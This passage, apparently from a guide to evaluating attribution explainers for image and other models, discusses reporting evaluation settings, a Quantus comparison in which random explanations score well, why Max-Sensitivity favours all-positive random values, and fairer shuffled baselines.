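- the explainer's blank input and number of steps
- any summing over channels or grouping of columns
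- the random seed and the number of repeated runs

If several settings are equally defensible, it is better to run them all and report how often the ranking changes than to choose one. Each setting needs a few repeated runs so that noise isn't mistaken for an effect of the setting.

Using several metrics helps only if they can fail in different ways. Pixel-Flipping and a localisation metric make a useful pair where a mask exists, because only Pixel-Flipping depends on a replacement value.

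Scoring a random explanation gives a baseline for judging other scores. Another part of the Quantus tutorial compares five explainers with explanations made of random numbers, using ImageNet photographs, apparently the 15 it loads.

| Explainer | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.182 | 1.18 |
| FusionGrad | 0.148 | 1.40 |
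| Random numbers | 0.133 | 0.71 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.123 | 1.82 |
| Plain gradients | 0.112 | 0.87 |
| GradCAM | 0.013 | 6.39 |

The random numbers beat three of the five explainers on faithfulness and all five on robustness. The results for the real explainers may contain a fault, because four of them have identical scores on two other metrics. The random row is still informative because its true faithfulness is zero. With ten subsets for each of 15 pictures, its score of 0.133 is within the range of chance, and most of the explainers differ by no more than that.

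The random explainer's robustness result looks absurd because it returns new numbers every time, but it can be explained if the metric divides the change in the attribution by the attribution's size. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would then differ by about 0.71, because the numbers are all positive and average 0.5, compared with 1.41 for lists centred on zero. The random explainer's advantage would therefore come from having no negative values.

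A fairer control shuffles the values of each real attribution among the features, which keeps their signs and sizes and changes only their positions. In a time series, shuffling single points would break up connected stretches, and removing scattered points has a different effect from removing a block. Shifting the whole attribution by a random number of time steps keeps those stretches together. In a table, the one-hot columns of a categorical feature should move together.
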